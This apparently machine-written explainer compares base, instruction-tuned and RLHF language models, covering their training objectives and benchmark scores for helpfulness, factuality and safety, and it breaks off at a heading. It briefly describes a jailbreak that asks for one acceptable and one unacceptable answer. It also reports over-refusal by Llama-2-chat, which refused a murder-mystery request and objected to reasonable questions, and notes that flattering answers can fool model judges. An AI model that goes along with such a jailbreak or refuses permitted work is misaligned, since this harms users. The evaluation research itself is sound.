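# Base, instruction-tuned and RLHF language models compared on helpfulness, factuality, safety and length

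## How base, instruction-tuned and RLHF models are made and rated

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its first and longest stage of training, called pretraining, uses trillions of tokens from web pages, books and code and produces a base model. Products such as ChatGPT run on models that are trained further. Developers first fine-tune the base model on example answers, which is called instruction tuning or supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They then train it on judgements about which of two answers is better. The best-known method for this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). All three kinds of model can share the same architecture and pretraining, but people rate their answers very differently for helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

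### The base model

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next token in a text. A base model therefore treats a question as part of a document to continue. If the document is most likely a quiz, the model writes more questions. *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives the example "What is the capital of France?", which a base model may follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy. In an exercise from the same chapter, the small base model OLMo 2 1B rambles, repeats the prompt and produces garbled role labels before tuning.

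A base model can still contain the right answer, but it tends not to stop after giving it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model first named George W. Bush, then continued with text about the governor of Florida, deadlines for a gambling law and the 2009 calendar. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on that base, named Bush, gave the dates of both terms and stopped. Base models also reproduce the patterns of their training data indiscriminately, including misinformation and abuse, as Barolo (2026) points out in *From Tokens to Agents*.

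### Instruction tuning

Instruction tuning continues the pretraining procedure on a set of prompts, each paired with an answer worth imitating. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used about 13,000 prompts, with answers written by hired labelers, for the first step in turning OpenAI's base model GPT-3 into the assistant InstructGPT. Current recipes use far more prompts, and *Instruction Fine-Tuning* recommends around a million. A chat template wraps every message in special markers that show who wrote it, and another marker ends the answer.

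For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $T$ tokens, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability it gives to the next answer token after the prompt and the answer so far. The sum covers answer tokens only. Training code masks the prompt, so the model learns to write replies and gets no practice at writing users' questions. In every other respect this is the pretraining loss, applied with smaller steps (for OLMo 2, the peak learning rate fell from $3 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1 \times 10^{-5}$). What comes out is an SFT model, which answers in the expected form and stops.

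The loss depends only on the demonstrated answer, so it carries no information about which other answers would have been better or worse. It is also an imperfect measure of what people like. The SFT models of Ouyang and colleagues began to overfit after one pass through the data, meaning their predictions on unseen examples got worse, but further passes still raised their human ratings. The final models were trained for sixteen passes.

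### Preference training

The next stage uses comparisons, which people can often make more easily than they can write a good answer themselves. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 preference pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. The developers used these pairs to train a reward model, which is a copy of an SFT model with an output layer that returns a single score $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

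The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Suppose the reward model scores one answer 2.0 and another 0.8. The difference is 1.2, and $\sigma(1.2) = 1/(1 + 0.301) \approx 0.77$, so the model predicts that people will choose the first answer 77% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.8 would give the same prediction, because, as Lambert notes, only the difference counts. A reward score therefore has no absolute meaning, and a high one does not certify a good answer.

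Training lowers the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

averaged over pairs of a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$. In the example, the loss is 0.26 if people did choose the first answer and 1.46 if they chose the second, so a wrong prediction moves the weights much more. The reward models that Ouyang and colleagues tested predicted the choices of the labelers they had learned from with 72.4% accuracy, and those of labelers outside the training data with 69.6%.

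RLHF proper then needs only prompts, about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT. The SFT model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), shifts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The quantity to maximize, in the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, is

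$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model at the start of the run. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new model has drifted from it:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big]$$

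The penalty is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows when the new model often writes things that the reference model would hardly ever write. It matters because the reward model is reliable only on answers like those it was trained on. If the language model drifts too far from the reference model, it can produce text that scores well but reads badly. Lambert lists repetition, sudden changes of language, and fluent reasoning with wildly wrong answers among the symptoms.

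The objective has an exact solution, which shows what RLHF does to a model:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The ideal RLHF model reweights the reference model's answers by reward, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\beta = 1$, one extra point of reward multiplies an answer's relative odds by about 2.7. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor is about 22,000, so when the penalty is small, the reward model's scores, including mistaken ones, can override the reference model's probabilities almost entirely.

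Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from this solution. Solving it for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes the difference. Rafailov and colleagues could therefore train the language model on preference pairs directly, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right)$$

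Each DPO training step makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model currently ranks the pair the wrong way round. DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, which saves considerable compute. In a comparison on the same prompts, *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that PPO took about 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took 4 hours on one. PPO's average benchmark scores were slightly lower, but *Tulu 3* notes that its PPO setup had little tuning.

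Many recent recipes add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which keeps the KL penalty but replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3*, which introduced the name, gave 10 points for a correct maths answer or a satisfied constraint, such as a word limit, and zero otherwise.

### One prompt, three styles

Suppose someone types "How do I stop crying when I chop onions?" The continuations below are illustrations of typical styles, and no model produced them. A base model might carry on the web page:

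> How do I get the smell of garlic off my hands? How do I keep basil from going black? See all 46 kitchen questions. Posted by Marta in Tips, 12 comments.

An SFT model might answer as a brisk human demonstrator would:

> Chill the onion for half an hour before you cut it, and use a sharp knife.

An RLHF model might write:

Cutting an onion releases a gas that irritates your eyes. To reduce how much reaches you, you can chill the onion for about 30 minutes first, use a sharp knife, which crushes fewer cells, and work under an extractor fan or near an open window. If you only try one of these, I'd suggest sharpening the knife.

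### How people and programs rate the answers

Most published figures for helpfulness come from pairwise comparisons. Raters see two answers to one prompt and pick the better, and a model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins against a fixed opponent. This method is quick and sensitive to small differences, but it doesn't show whether both answers were poor, and it combines every quality into one verdict. Raters might also prefer a long answer where a user in the middle of cooking might prefer a short one. The labelers of Ouyang and colleagues agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, so a good part of any win rate depends on who judged. They hadn't written the prompts and could only guess what the user wanted. Ratings also depend on the instructions raters receive. The InstructGPT team told labelers to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, but truthfulness and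 harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

The same labelers also gave each answer an overall score from 1 to 7 and eleven yes-or-no labels, including whether it failed to follow the instruction, made something up or gave harmful advice. These labels separate qualities that a single choice between answers combines, so they show where a model improved. However, most of the categories occurred too rarely in ordinary prompts to show statistically significant differences between the models. Some labels also require information that a reader can't have. The team dropped an early label, "potentially harmful", because it required too much speculation about how someone would use the text.

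Model judges, which are language models prompted to compare or mark answers, have taken over much of this work because they are cheap. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that preference labels from a model scale well but may carry the judge's biases. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, says that flattering or misleading answers can win over a learned judge, so training against one improves taste more than correctness. If similar judges supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts, a rising score may partly reflect the model learning the judge's preferences. The last stage of training can also lower a model's score on one measure and raise it on another. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report that their 32-billion-parameter Instruct model had a judged win rate, adjusted for answer length, of 42.2 after SFT,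 69.7 after DPO and 59.8 after RLVR. Over the same three stages, its score on MATH, a set of competition problems with checkable answers, rose from 74.4 to 86.6 to 93.4.

Claim-by-claim fact checking is slower and narrower than pairwise rating. A person or a program splits an answer into separate factual claims, looks for evidence on each, and reports the share that the evidence supports. This catches errors that a pairwise rater would miss, such as a false date in a fluent paragraph. But an answer can score 100% by making two safe claims and leaving out what the user needed, and a true claim lowers the score if the search finds nothing on it. The score also doesn't measure calibration, such as whether the model sounded sure of its errors. The InstructGPT paper used rougher measures, which were a label for invented content in tasks such as summarization and the TruthfulQA question set, and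 it concedes that these capture only a small part of truthfulness.

### Why a stage is hard to isolate

An RLHF model has normally been through SFT, so comparing it with a base model measures the effects of both stages together. Comparing it with the SFT model it started from shows what preference training adds. SFT usually comes first because reinforcement learning strengthens answers that the model already sometimes gives, and *What Broke & Why* observes that it cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. The exceptions, such as the Olmo 3 RL-Zero models, which go straight from the base model to RLVR, are research models.

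Differences in training data are the larger problem when comparing models. Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, using the same supervised method as for their SFT model, which was trained on labelers' demonstrations. Against that SFT model, where 50% would mean parity, the T0 version won 26.8% of comparisons and the FLAN version 29.8%. InstructGPT, which added RLHF, won 73.4%. Changing the data moved the win rate about as far as adding RLHF did, so a difference between one company's SFT model and another's RLHF model could come from either.

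Using the same base model does not necessarily make a comparison controlled either. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage pipeline that starts from GLM-4.5-Air-Base and compares the result with GLM-4.5-Air, the vendor's own assistant built on the same weights. The two models differ in all their training after pretraining. The same label can also cover different training methods. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between models, used a base, an SFT and an "aligned" checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) from each of seven families. "Aligned" meant DPO in four families and some form of reinforcement learning in the other three.

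The best evidence comes from developers who publish a checkpoint after every stage of one pipeline, as the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 teams do. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) does the same for a newer model. Each stage also uses its own data, so the difference between neighbouring checkpoints reflects both the method and the dataset. Ettinger and colleagues came closer to separating the two. They took a 7-billion-parameter SFT checkpoint that averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks and continued SFT on the chosen answers from their preference data, which a strong model had written. The average fell to 64.5. They also ran DPO on the same chosen answers, each paired with a rejected answer from a much weaker model, and the average rose to 72.9. Both runs used the same chosen answers, so the gain came from the contrast with the rejected ones. The benchmarks mostly tested reasoning and knowledge, so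 the result may not carry over to ratings of helpfulness or safety.

The base model is also an uncertain baseline. The Olmo 3 team deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the later part of base training, so the model learns some of what SFT teaches before SFT begins. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that nobody can rule out text by other language models in the training data of recent base models such as Llama and Mistral. It uses the older davinci-002 as a base model relatively free of such text. A comparison that finds little difference between a 2025 base model and its SFT successor may therefore understate what tuning does to a model trained without instruction data or text by other models.

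Finally, researchers have to get a base model to answer before anyone can rate it, usually by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. The style of those examples can carry over into the answers. To account for this, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), which follows Olmo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B through their training stages, prompts each base model with three examples in two versions, one with lists and bold type and one with the same content but no formatting. Ouyang and colleagues chose their prompt through a competition in which two of them each spent an hour looking for the opening that gave GPT-3 the highest reward-model score. This made the prompted GPT-3 a stronger baseline than GPT-3 without the prompt.

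## Six quality ratings compared across the three kinds of model

A win rate alone can't show whether a tuned model is more accurate, safer or only more pleasant to read. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (December 2023), Lin, Ravichander and colleagues scored answers separately for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth, engagement and safety. Their comparison includes a base model, an SFT model and an RLHF model, all based on the same pretrained weights from Meta's Llama 2.

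### Scores for Llama 2 and its tuned versions

The team built just-eval-instruct from 1,000 prompts in five existing collections. 800 are ordinary requests, from everyday advice to maths, coding and role-play. The other 200 test safety with requests meant to provoke harmful answers. GPT-4 read each ordinary prompt with one model's answer and gave the answer five scores from 1 to 5, with a short reason for each. ChatGPT scored answers to the other 200 prompts for safety in the same way. A 1 meant that the answer promoted harm or gave dangerous instructions, and a 5 meant that it did not go along with the request at all. The example commands in *just eval*, AI2 Mosaic's evaluation code, specify the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

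The base models received a template with only two headings, one above the user's question and one where the answer should begin. In the table, 7B and 70B mean 7 billion and 70 billion weights.

| Model | Last training stage | Helpfulness | Clarity | Factuality | Depth | Engagement | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 3.05 | 3.83 | 3.14 | 2.69 | 3.09 | 1.57 |
| Vicuna-7B | SFT | 4.43 | 4.85 | 4.33 | 4.04 | 4.51 | 4.60 |
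| Llama-2-7B-chat | RLHF | 4.10 | 4.83 | 4.26 | 3.91 | 4.70 | 5.00 |
| Llama-2-70B | Base | 3.70 | 4.31 | 3.78 | 3.19 | 3.50 | 1.50 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat | RLHF | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.00 |

The SFT model beats the 7B base model by a wide margin on every rating, scoring 1.38 points higher on helpfulness, 1.19 higher on factuality and 3.03 higher on safety. The differences between the SFT and RLHF models are much smaller and go both ways. The RLHF model scores 0.33 lower on helpfulness, 0.13 lower on depth and 0.07 lower on factuality, but 0.19 higher on engagement and 0.40 higher on safety. Averaged over all six ratings, the SFT model scores 4.46 and the RLHF model 4.47, so the averages don't show that the SFT model is more helpful and the RLHF model is safer.

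Tuning raises the safety score, but increasing the size of the base model does not. The 70B base model scores 0.65 higher than the 7B one on helpfulness and 0.64 higher on factuality, but slightly lower on safety. The larger model has learned more facts and writes better, but it is just as likely to continue a harmful text. The table has no 70B SFT model, but the 70B RLHF model scores 0.80 higher than the 70B base model on helpfulness and 3.50 higher on safety.

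Lin and colleagues checked the judges against people. Annotators approved 94.1% of the GPT-4 explanations, and their own choices between pairs of answers matched the GPT-based verdicts 87.8% of the time. The second figure is less impressive because ties were common. In the two human comparisons with published results, which set tuned models against base models with a longer prompt, annotators called 71.1% and 75.1% of the pairs a tie. If the 87.8% counts ties, a judge that called every pair a tie would have agreed with people almost three times in four.

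### Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are separate branches

In the three 7B rows, Vicuna and Llama-2-chat are separate fine-tunes of the same base model, Llama 2. LMSYS made Vicuna by fine-tuning Llama 2 on conversations that people had held with ChatGPT. Since ChatGPT is an RLHF model, Vicuna learned by imitation many of the habits that preference training had given ChatGPT, presumably including its refusals. Meta made Llama-2-chat with its own SFT data followed by RLHF. The large gap between the base model and Vicuna therefore shows what SFT can do when the demonstrations come from an RLHF model, and SFT on answers by human writers might do less. The small gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat mixes the effect of RLHF with every other difference between the two teams' data and goals.

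Mistral-7B-Instruct, an SFT model built by a different company on a different base model, scored 4.36 for helpfulness and 4.75 for safety. Like Vicuna, it was more helpful and less safe than Llama-2-7B-chat. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to Vicuna, but it could still be specific to Llama-2-chat.

Llama-2-chat was cautious. Lin and colleagues ran it with Meta's recommended system prompt, a standing instruction that includes avoiding harmful or unethical content, and they note that such prompts may make a model more cautious. When a user wanted a creative twist for a murder mystery, the 70B version refused and suggested a scavenger hunt instead. GPT-4 gave that answer 1 for helpfulness. A few refusals like this can lower an average a lot. If Llama-2-7B-chat had matched Vicuna's average on every prompt it answered and scored 1 on every prompt it refused, refusing 9.6% of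 the 800 ordinary prompts would account for the entire 0.33-point fall in helpfulness. The same refusals would have lowered depth by 0.29, but it fell by only 0.13, so either refusals were rarer than that or the other answers went into more detail. The RLHF answers were in fact about a third longer.

The factuality score needs the most caution. GPT-4 saw the question and the answer but had no retrieved evidence to check them against. It could catch mistakes it knew about, and gave Mistral-7B-Instruct a 1 for denying that Facebook had changed its name. But it gave the murder-mystery refusal a 3 for factuality while explaining that it contained no factual errors, and gave another model's ten invented plot twists a 5 while explaining that they contained no factual information. Refusals at the rate in the example above would lower the average by 0.13, more than the actual fall of 0.07, so the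 RLHF model could have scored lower on factuality without making any more false claims. GPT-4 also gave all five scores in one reply, so a rambling answer from a base model may have lost points for factuality because it was bad in other ways.

Many of the scores are also close to the maximum. Both RLHF models average 5.00 for safety, so we can't tell from these prompts whether one is safer than the other. Llama-2-7B-chat scores 0.40 higher on safety than Vicuna, which is the largest gain possible from Vicuna's 4.60. The two tuned 7B models are 0.02 apart on clarity, which could easily be because the judge gives almost any well-formed answer a 5.

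Human ratings on a similar scale support that suspicion. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) had two groups of paid workers and two model judges rate answers from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness. The model judges gave most answers a 5 for understandability, while people gave lower scores more often. GPT-4's scores for single answers correlated with those of the two human groups at 0.66 and 0.56, where 1 would be perfect agreement. After averaging over each set of prompts, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. An average over 800 prompts, like those in the table, is therefore far more trustworthy than GPT-4's rating of any one answer. But the study covered four chat models and no base model, so it can't show whether people would rate a base model as harshly as GPT-4 did.

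### Misleading questions and jailbreaks

*FFT* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a second benchmark that covers the same family of models, but its results differ. It uses 2,116 prompts to test factuality, fairness and toxicity under difficult conditions. Factuality and non-toxicity scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is better. The last column measures how much a model's decisions vary with a person's gender, race or religion, so lower is better.

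| Model | Last training stage | Factuality | Non-toxicity | Disparity between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Base | 0.102 | 0.418 | 0.560 |
| Vicuna-7B | SFT | 0.143 | 0.448 | 0.591 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | RLHF | 0.402 | 0.838 | 0.892 |
| Llama-2-13B | Base | 0.132 | 0.573 | 0.545 |
| Vicuna-13B | SFT | 0.249 | 0.516 | 0.601 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | RLHF | 0.550 | 0.807 | 0.767 |

On FFT, the 7B RLHF model's factuality score is almost three times Vicuna's, whereas Lin and colleagues scored it slightly below Vicuna. The two benchmarks measure different things as factuality. In FFT, 690 prompts contain common misconceptions, such as the belief that the Cape of Good Hope is the southernmost point of Africa, and another 300 ask about people, places or events that don't exist. An answer counts as correct if it rejects the misconception or declines to describe the invented subject, so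 a model that objected to every question would get full marks. Llama-2-chat objects often. When asked a reasonable question about gaps in the fossil record, the 7B version replied that the question itself might not be factually accurate. Its lead in FFT is good evidence that it accepts fewer false premises, but only weak evidence that its ordinary statements are more often true.

The base models' factuality scores are even less informative, because a score near 0.1 mostly reflects a failure to answer. The models received the bare questions without a template or examples, and Cui and colleagues observe that they often just continued the text and gave no valid answer.

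Cui and colleagues tested toxicity by wrapping 526 provocative questions in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training. The prompt told the model to write one acceptable answer and one unacceptable one. They scored the unacceptable answer, or the whole reply if the model did not produce one. Vicuna did barely better than its base model at 7B and worse at 13B, while the RLHF models did far better at both sizes. But on the plain harmful requests in just-eval-instruct, Vicuna had already made most of the improvement over the base model. Imitating ChatGPT evidently taught Vicuna to refuse obvious harmful requests but not disguised ones. It may even have made the jailbreak more effective, because the jailbreak only works if the model can follow its instructions. At both sizes, an automatic classifier that scored the responses without the questions rated Vicuna's wording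 as more toxic than the base model's.

The RLHF versions of Llama 2 did worst on fairness, but the measure is hard to interpret. It counts refusals, so a model looks unfair if it declines to judge some groups more often than others. The base models gave nearly the same reply whoever the prompt described, which produces a good score without any fair judgement. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also went through RLHF, and they had the lowest disparities of the nine models, at 0.468 and 0.483. So RLHF doesn't increase disparity in general, though something in Meta's training method may have.

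### Tuned models against their own starting points

Studies such as *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* avoid the problem of separate branches by comparing each model with the checkpoint it was trained from.

In this 2023 paper, annotators preferred an English-language RLHF model to its own SFT model by 62% to 5% on prompts that test harmlessness, and the rest were ties. On prompts that test helpfulness, the margin was 44% to 30%. RLHF again had its largest effect on safety, but helpfulness also rose a little, which suggests that the drop in helpfulness between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat is specific to those two models rather than a general effect of RLHF.

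*Safe RLHF* (2023) reports that three rounds of training made Alpaca-7B, an SFT model, more helpful and less harmful. Human raters put the final model 364 Elo points ahead of the original on helpfulness and 238 ahead on harmlessness, equivalent to winning about 89% and 80% of comparisons. Harmful answers on the evaluation set fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The method trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, so that a loss on either is not hidden in a single reward.

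Preference training can also make a model more helpful but less safe. In *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), SFT raised OPT-350M's helpfulness rate from 22% to 56% and its harmlessness rate from 42% to 48%. DPO after SFT raised helpfulness to 66% but lowered harmlessness to 44%. OPT-350M is very small, so it may not be representative.

Even within safety, SFT and DPO can improve different things. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), which tested refusals in Hausa, SFT made the refusals more fluent. Adding DPO kept the refusal rate on harmful prompts at 100% and reduced it to 11% on harmless ones. DPO only rewards preferring one answer over another, so it did not reward writing good Hausa.

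### Four preference methods from one SFT model

The fullest recent comparison holds the base model, the SFT checkpoint and the preference data fixed, and changes the training method. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) started with LLaMA-7B, Meta's first-generation model from 2023, after SFT on a set of general instructions. They then trained four models on a mixture of ordinary and safety-related preference data, one each with PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each answer, instead of pairs of answers. ORPO adds a preference term to the SFT loss and needs no reference model. As a comparison, they also sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the unchanged SFT model and kept the one that PPO's reward model scored highest (best-of-16).

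Llama-3.1-70B compared each answer with a reference answer, one quality at a time. Each score is the share of answers it rated at least as good as the reference. Factuality here means accuracy and completeness, and conciseness means no unnecessary length. Proactivity measures whether a model that refuses a harmful request explains the problem and offers a constructive alternative. The unsafe rate is the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

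Each cell below has three percentages. The first comes from test prompts of the same kind as the training data. The other two come from collections the models had not trained on, which are AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions for factuality and conciseness, and BeaverTails and DataAdvisor for the safety columns. All figures are for a sampling temperature of 1.0, which lets the model vary its wording freely.

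| Method | Factuality | Conciseness | Unsafe rate (lower is better) | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 74.0 / 60.5 / 75.8 | 61.2 / 48.7 / 58.0 | 19.5 / 58.1 / 91.3 | 53.9 / 9.9 / 0.5 |
| Best-of-16 | 75.6 / 62.6 / 82.9 | 50.6 / 33.5 / 37.3 | 8.0 / 45.3 / 73.9 | 75.0 / 20.2 / 4.2 |
| PPO | 77.6 / 58.9 / 75.4 | 62.1 / 56.1 / 55.0 | 5.2 / 17.9 / 2.0 | 67.2 / 46.1 / 32.8 |
| DPO | 76.5 / 66.2 / 85.0 | 43.1 / 25.6 / 29.6 | 1.5 / 11.0 / 2.4 | 94.0 / 63.2 / 74.7 |
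| KTO | 79.7 / 66.9 / 85.8 | 40.1 / 31.9 / 37.9 | 4.0 / 28.6 / 34.3 | 86.3 / 36.8 / 23.5 |
| ORPO | 77.6 / 62.1 / 81.1 | 61.9 / 44.1 / 52.9 | 8.5 / 41.6 / 45.8 | 72.8 / 22.7 / 19.2 |

Safety changed most, as in the 2023 comparisons. On DataAdvisor, the SFT model gave harmful answers to 91.3% of requests, and PPO and DPO cut this to about 2%. As Janiak and colleagues acknowledge, the training method may not account for all of that drop, because the preference-trained models were trained on safety data and the SFT model was not. The differences between the four preference-training methods are better evidence of the method's effect, since all four used the same data. KTO and ORPO looked nearly as safe as PPO on familiar prompts but gave harmful answers to 34.3% and 45.8% of the DataAdvisor requests. Janiak and colleagues suggest that the SFT term in ORPO's loss may have limited its improvement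 in safety.

Best-of-16 uses the reward model only to choose among 16 answers from the SFT model. If the answers to each DataAdvisor request had been independent, all 16 would have been harmful only about 23% of the time, and a perfect selector could have reduced the unsafe rate to that level. The actual rate was 73.9%, so either the SFT model gave much the same harmful answer every time or the reward model often failed to choose a safe one. PPO training against the same reward model reduced the rate to 2.0%, so changing the weights improved safety far more than choosing among the SFT model's answers.

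These safety gains came with little over-refusal. Across the three ordinary test sets, the highest over-refusal rate for any preference-trained model was PPO's 5.2% on AlpacaEval. But the measured rate depends on which model is the judge. GPT-4o agreed with Llama-3.1-70B on at least 98.8% of the over-refusal verdicts they both gave, while GPT-4o-mini agreed with either of them only about half the time.

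KTO and DPO scored highest for factuality on the unfamiliar prompts. PPO scored slightly below the SFT model on both sets. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so a score near 60% has a margin of error of about 3.4 points either way. The 1.6-point difference between PPO and SFT there could be due to chance, while KTO's 6.4-point lead over SFT is probably real. From familiar prompts to AlpacaEval, factuality fell 13.5 points for SFT and 18.8 for PPO. These figures don't quite support the claim by Janiak and colleagues that SFT had the weakest factuality on new kinds of prompts.

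There is also reason to doubt that KTO and DPO made the model more truthful. On AlpacaEval, ranking the six methods by conciseness almost exactly reverses their ranking by factuality. The judge's definition of factuality includes completeness, so a model can raise its score by writing more. Best-of-16 also gained 7.1 points over SFT on Sequential Instructions without changing the weights, so the SFT model could already write answers that gave much of the improvement. The one factuality test that checked claims against a source text used an automatic classifier to score Reddit summaries. The methods scored about the same on it, with the four preference-trained models between 80.5% and 81.2%. This result is closer to the tiny factuality gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat than to the FFT results, where a model could score higher simply by objecting more.

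Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2025) wrote in the abstract of their September preprint that DPO and KTO "excel in factual accuracy". In the abstract of the March 2026 version, they claim only that the two methods hold up best on unfamiliar prompts.

DPO had the best proactivity scores and the worst conciseness on both unfamiliar sets of prompts. Long answers leave room to explain a refusal and suggest something better, but on ordinary questions the extra length is padding. PPO was the best compromise because it stayed about as concise as the SFT model while offering far more guidance when it refused. Janiak and colleagues had expected PPO to produce longer answers, as an earlier PPO model trained on the ordinary preference data did, and suggest that the added safety data weakened that tendency.

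To measure diversity, they generated 16 answers to each prompt and averaged three measures of how much the answers differed. The methods scored almost the same on that average. A measure based on similarity of meaning showed clearer losses for DPO and KTO, while PPO's answers were slightly more varied than the SFT model's on two of the three instruction sets. These results therefore support the common view that preference training makes answers more alike, but only for some methods.

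To compare generalisation, the team subtracted each score on unfamiliar prompts from the matching score on familiar ones and averaged the differences over all five qualities. SFT lost 18.0 points on the first unfamiliar group and 19.8 on the second. PPO lost 10.0 and 7.9, and DPO lost 12.1 and 4.7. Most of PPO and DPO's advantage over SFT came from safety and proactivity. The differences also depend on the reference answers, which vary in quality between collections. Sequential Instructions contains harder versions of familiar prompts, yet every method except PPO scored higher on factuality there than on the originals.

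The judge's ratings are more trustworthy for some qualities than for others. Three annotators checked the judge on 1,920 pairs and agreed with it 98.4% of the time on safety, 84.8% on proactivity, 77.6% on factuality and 63.2% on conciseness. The answers came from four larger models, including Llama-3.1-70B itself, so agreement could differ for the weaker models in the study.

The ranking of methods may not carry over to other base models either. Janiak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment, without PPO, on Alibaba's Qwen2 model. On this model, KTO was safer than DPO on all three sets of harmful requests, with unsafe rates of 1.7%, 16.9% and 15.8%, compared with 7.3%, 42.4% and 42.1% for DPO.

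## Helpfulness: what imitation gives and what preference training adds

SFT teaches a model to copy good answers, while preference training pushes it towards answers that raters prefer. Separating the two contributions requires the same people to rate a base model, its SFT version and its RLHF version on the same prompts. OpenAI did this for InstructGPT in 2022.

### Labelers' choices in 2022

Ouyang and colleagues tested their models on prompts from customers whose data they had kept out of training. Labelers liked plain GPT-3 least. GPT-3 with a few worked examples in its prompt did better, the SFT model did better still, and the PPO models did best. Among models with 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with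 175 billion.

These figures allow an estimate of how much imitation and preference training each contributed. InstructGPT beat plain GPT-3 at odds of 5.7 to 1 and the SFT model at odds of 2.8 to 1 (a 73.4% win rate). If preferences combine as the Bradley-Terry model assumes, the SFT model would beat plain GPT-3 at odds of about 2 to 1, or 67% of the time. Imitation would then have doubled the odds of winning, and preference training would have nearly tripled them. The same arithmetic puts prompted GPT-3 about level with the SFT model, but labelers rated prompted GPT-3 lower, so the estimate is only rough.

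The test prompts could have favoured InstructGPT, because customers had written them for its early versions. The team therefore repeated the comparison with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results hardly changed. Labelers who had produced none of the training data had similar preferences. In the labelers' ratings, InstructGPT also kept to explicit limits, such as a two-paragraph answer, more often than GPT-3 and attempted the wrong task less often.

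SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days of computation and RLHF took 60, compared with 3,640 for pretraining. OpenAI's public announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), argues that so little training can't teach much that is new and mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. In one example that fits this argument well, someone asked what a list in a short program was for, and GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options without choosing one. On repeated tries, it answered the question about half the time. InstructGPT explained the list directly, though not quite correctly.

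### Invented content, toxicity and lost skills

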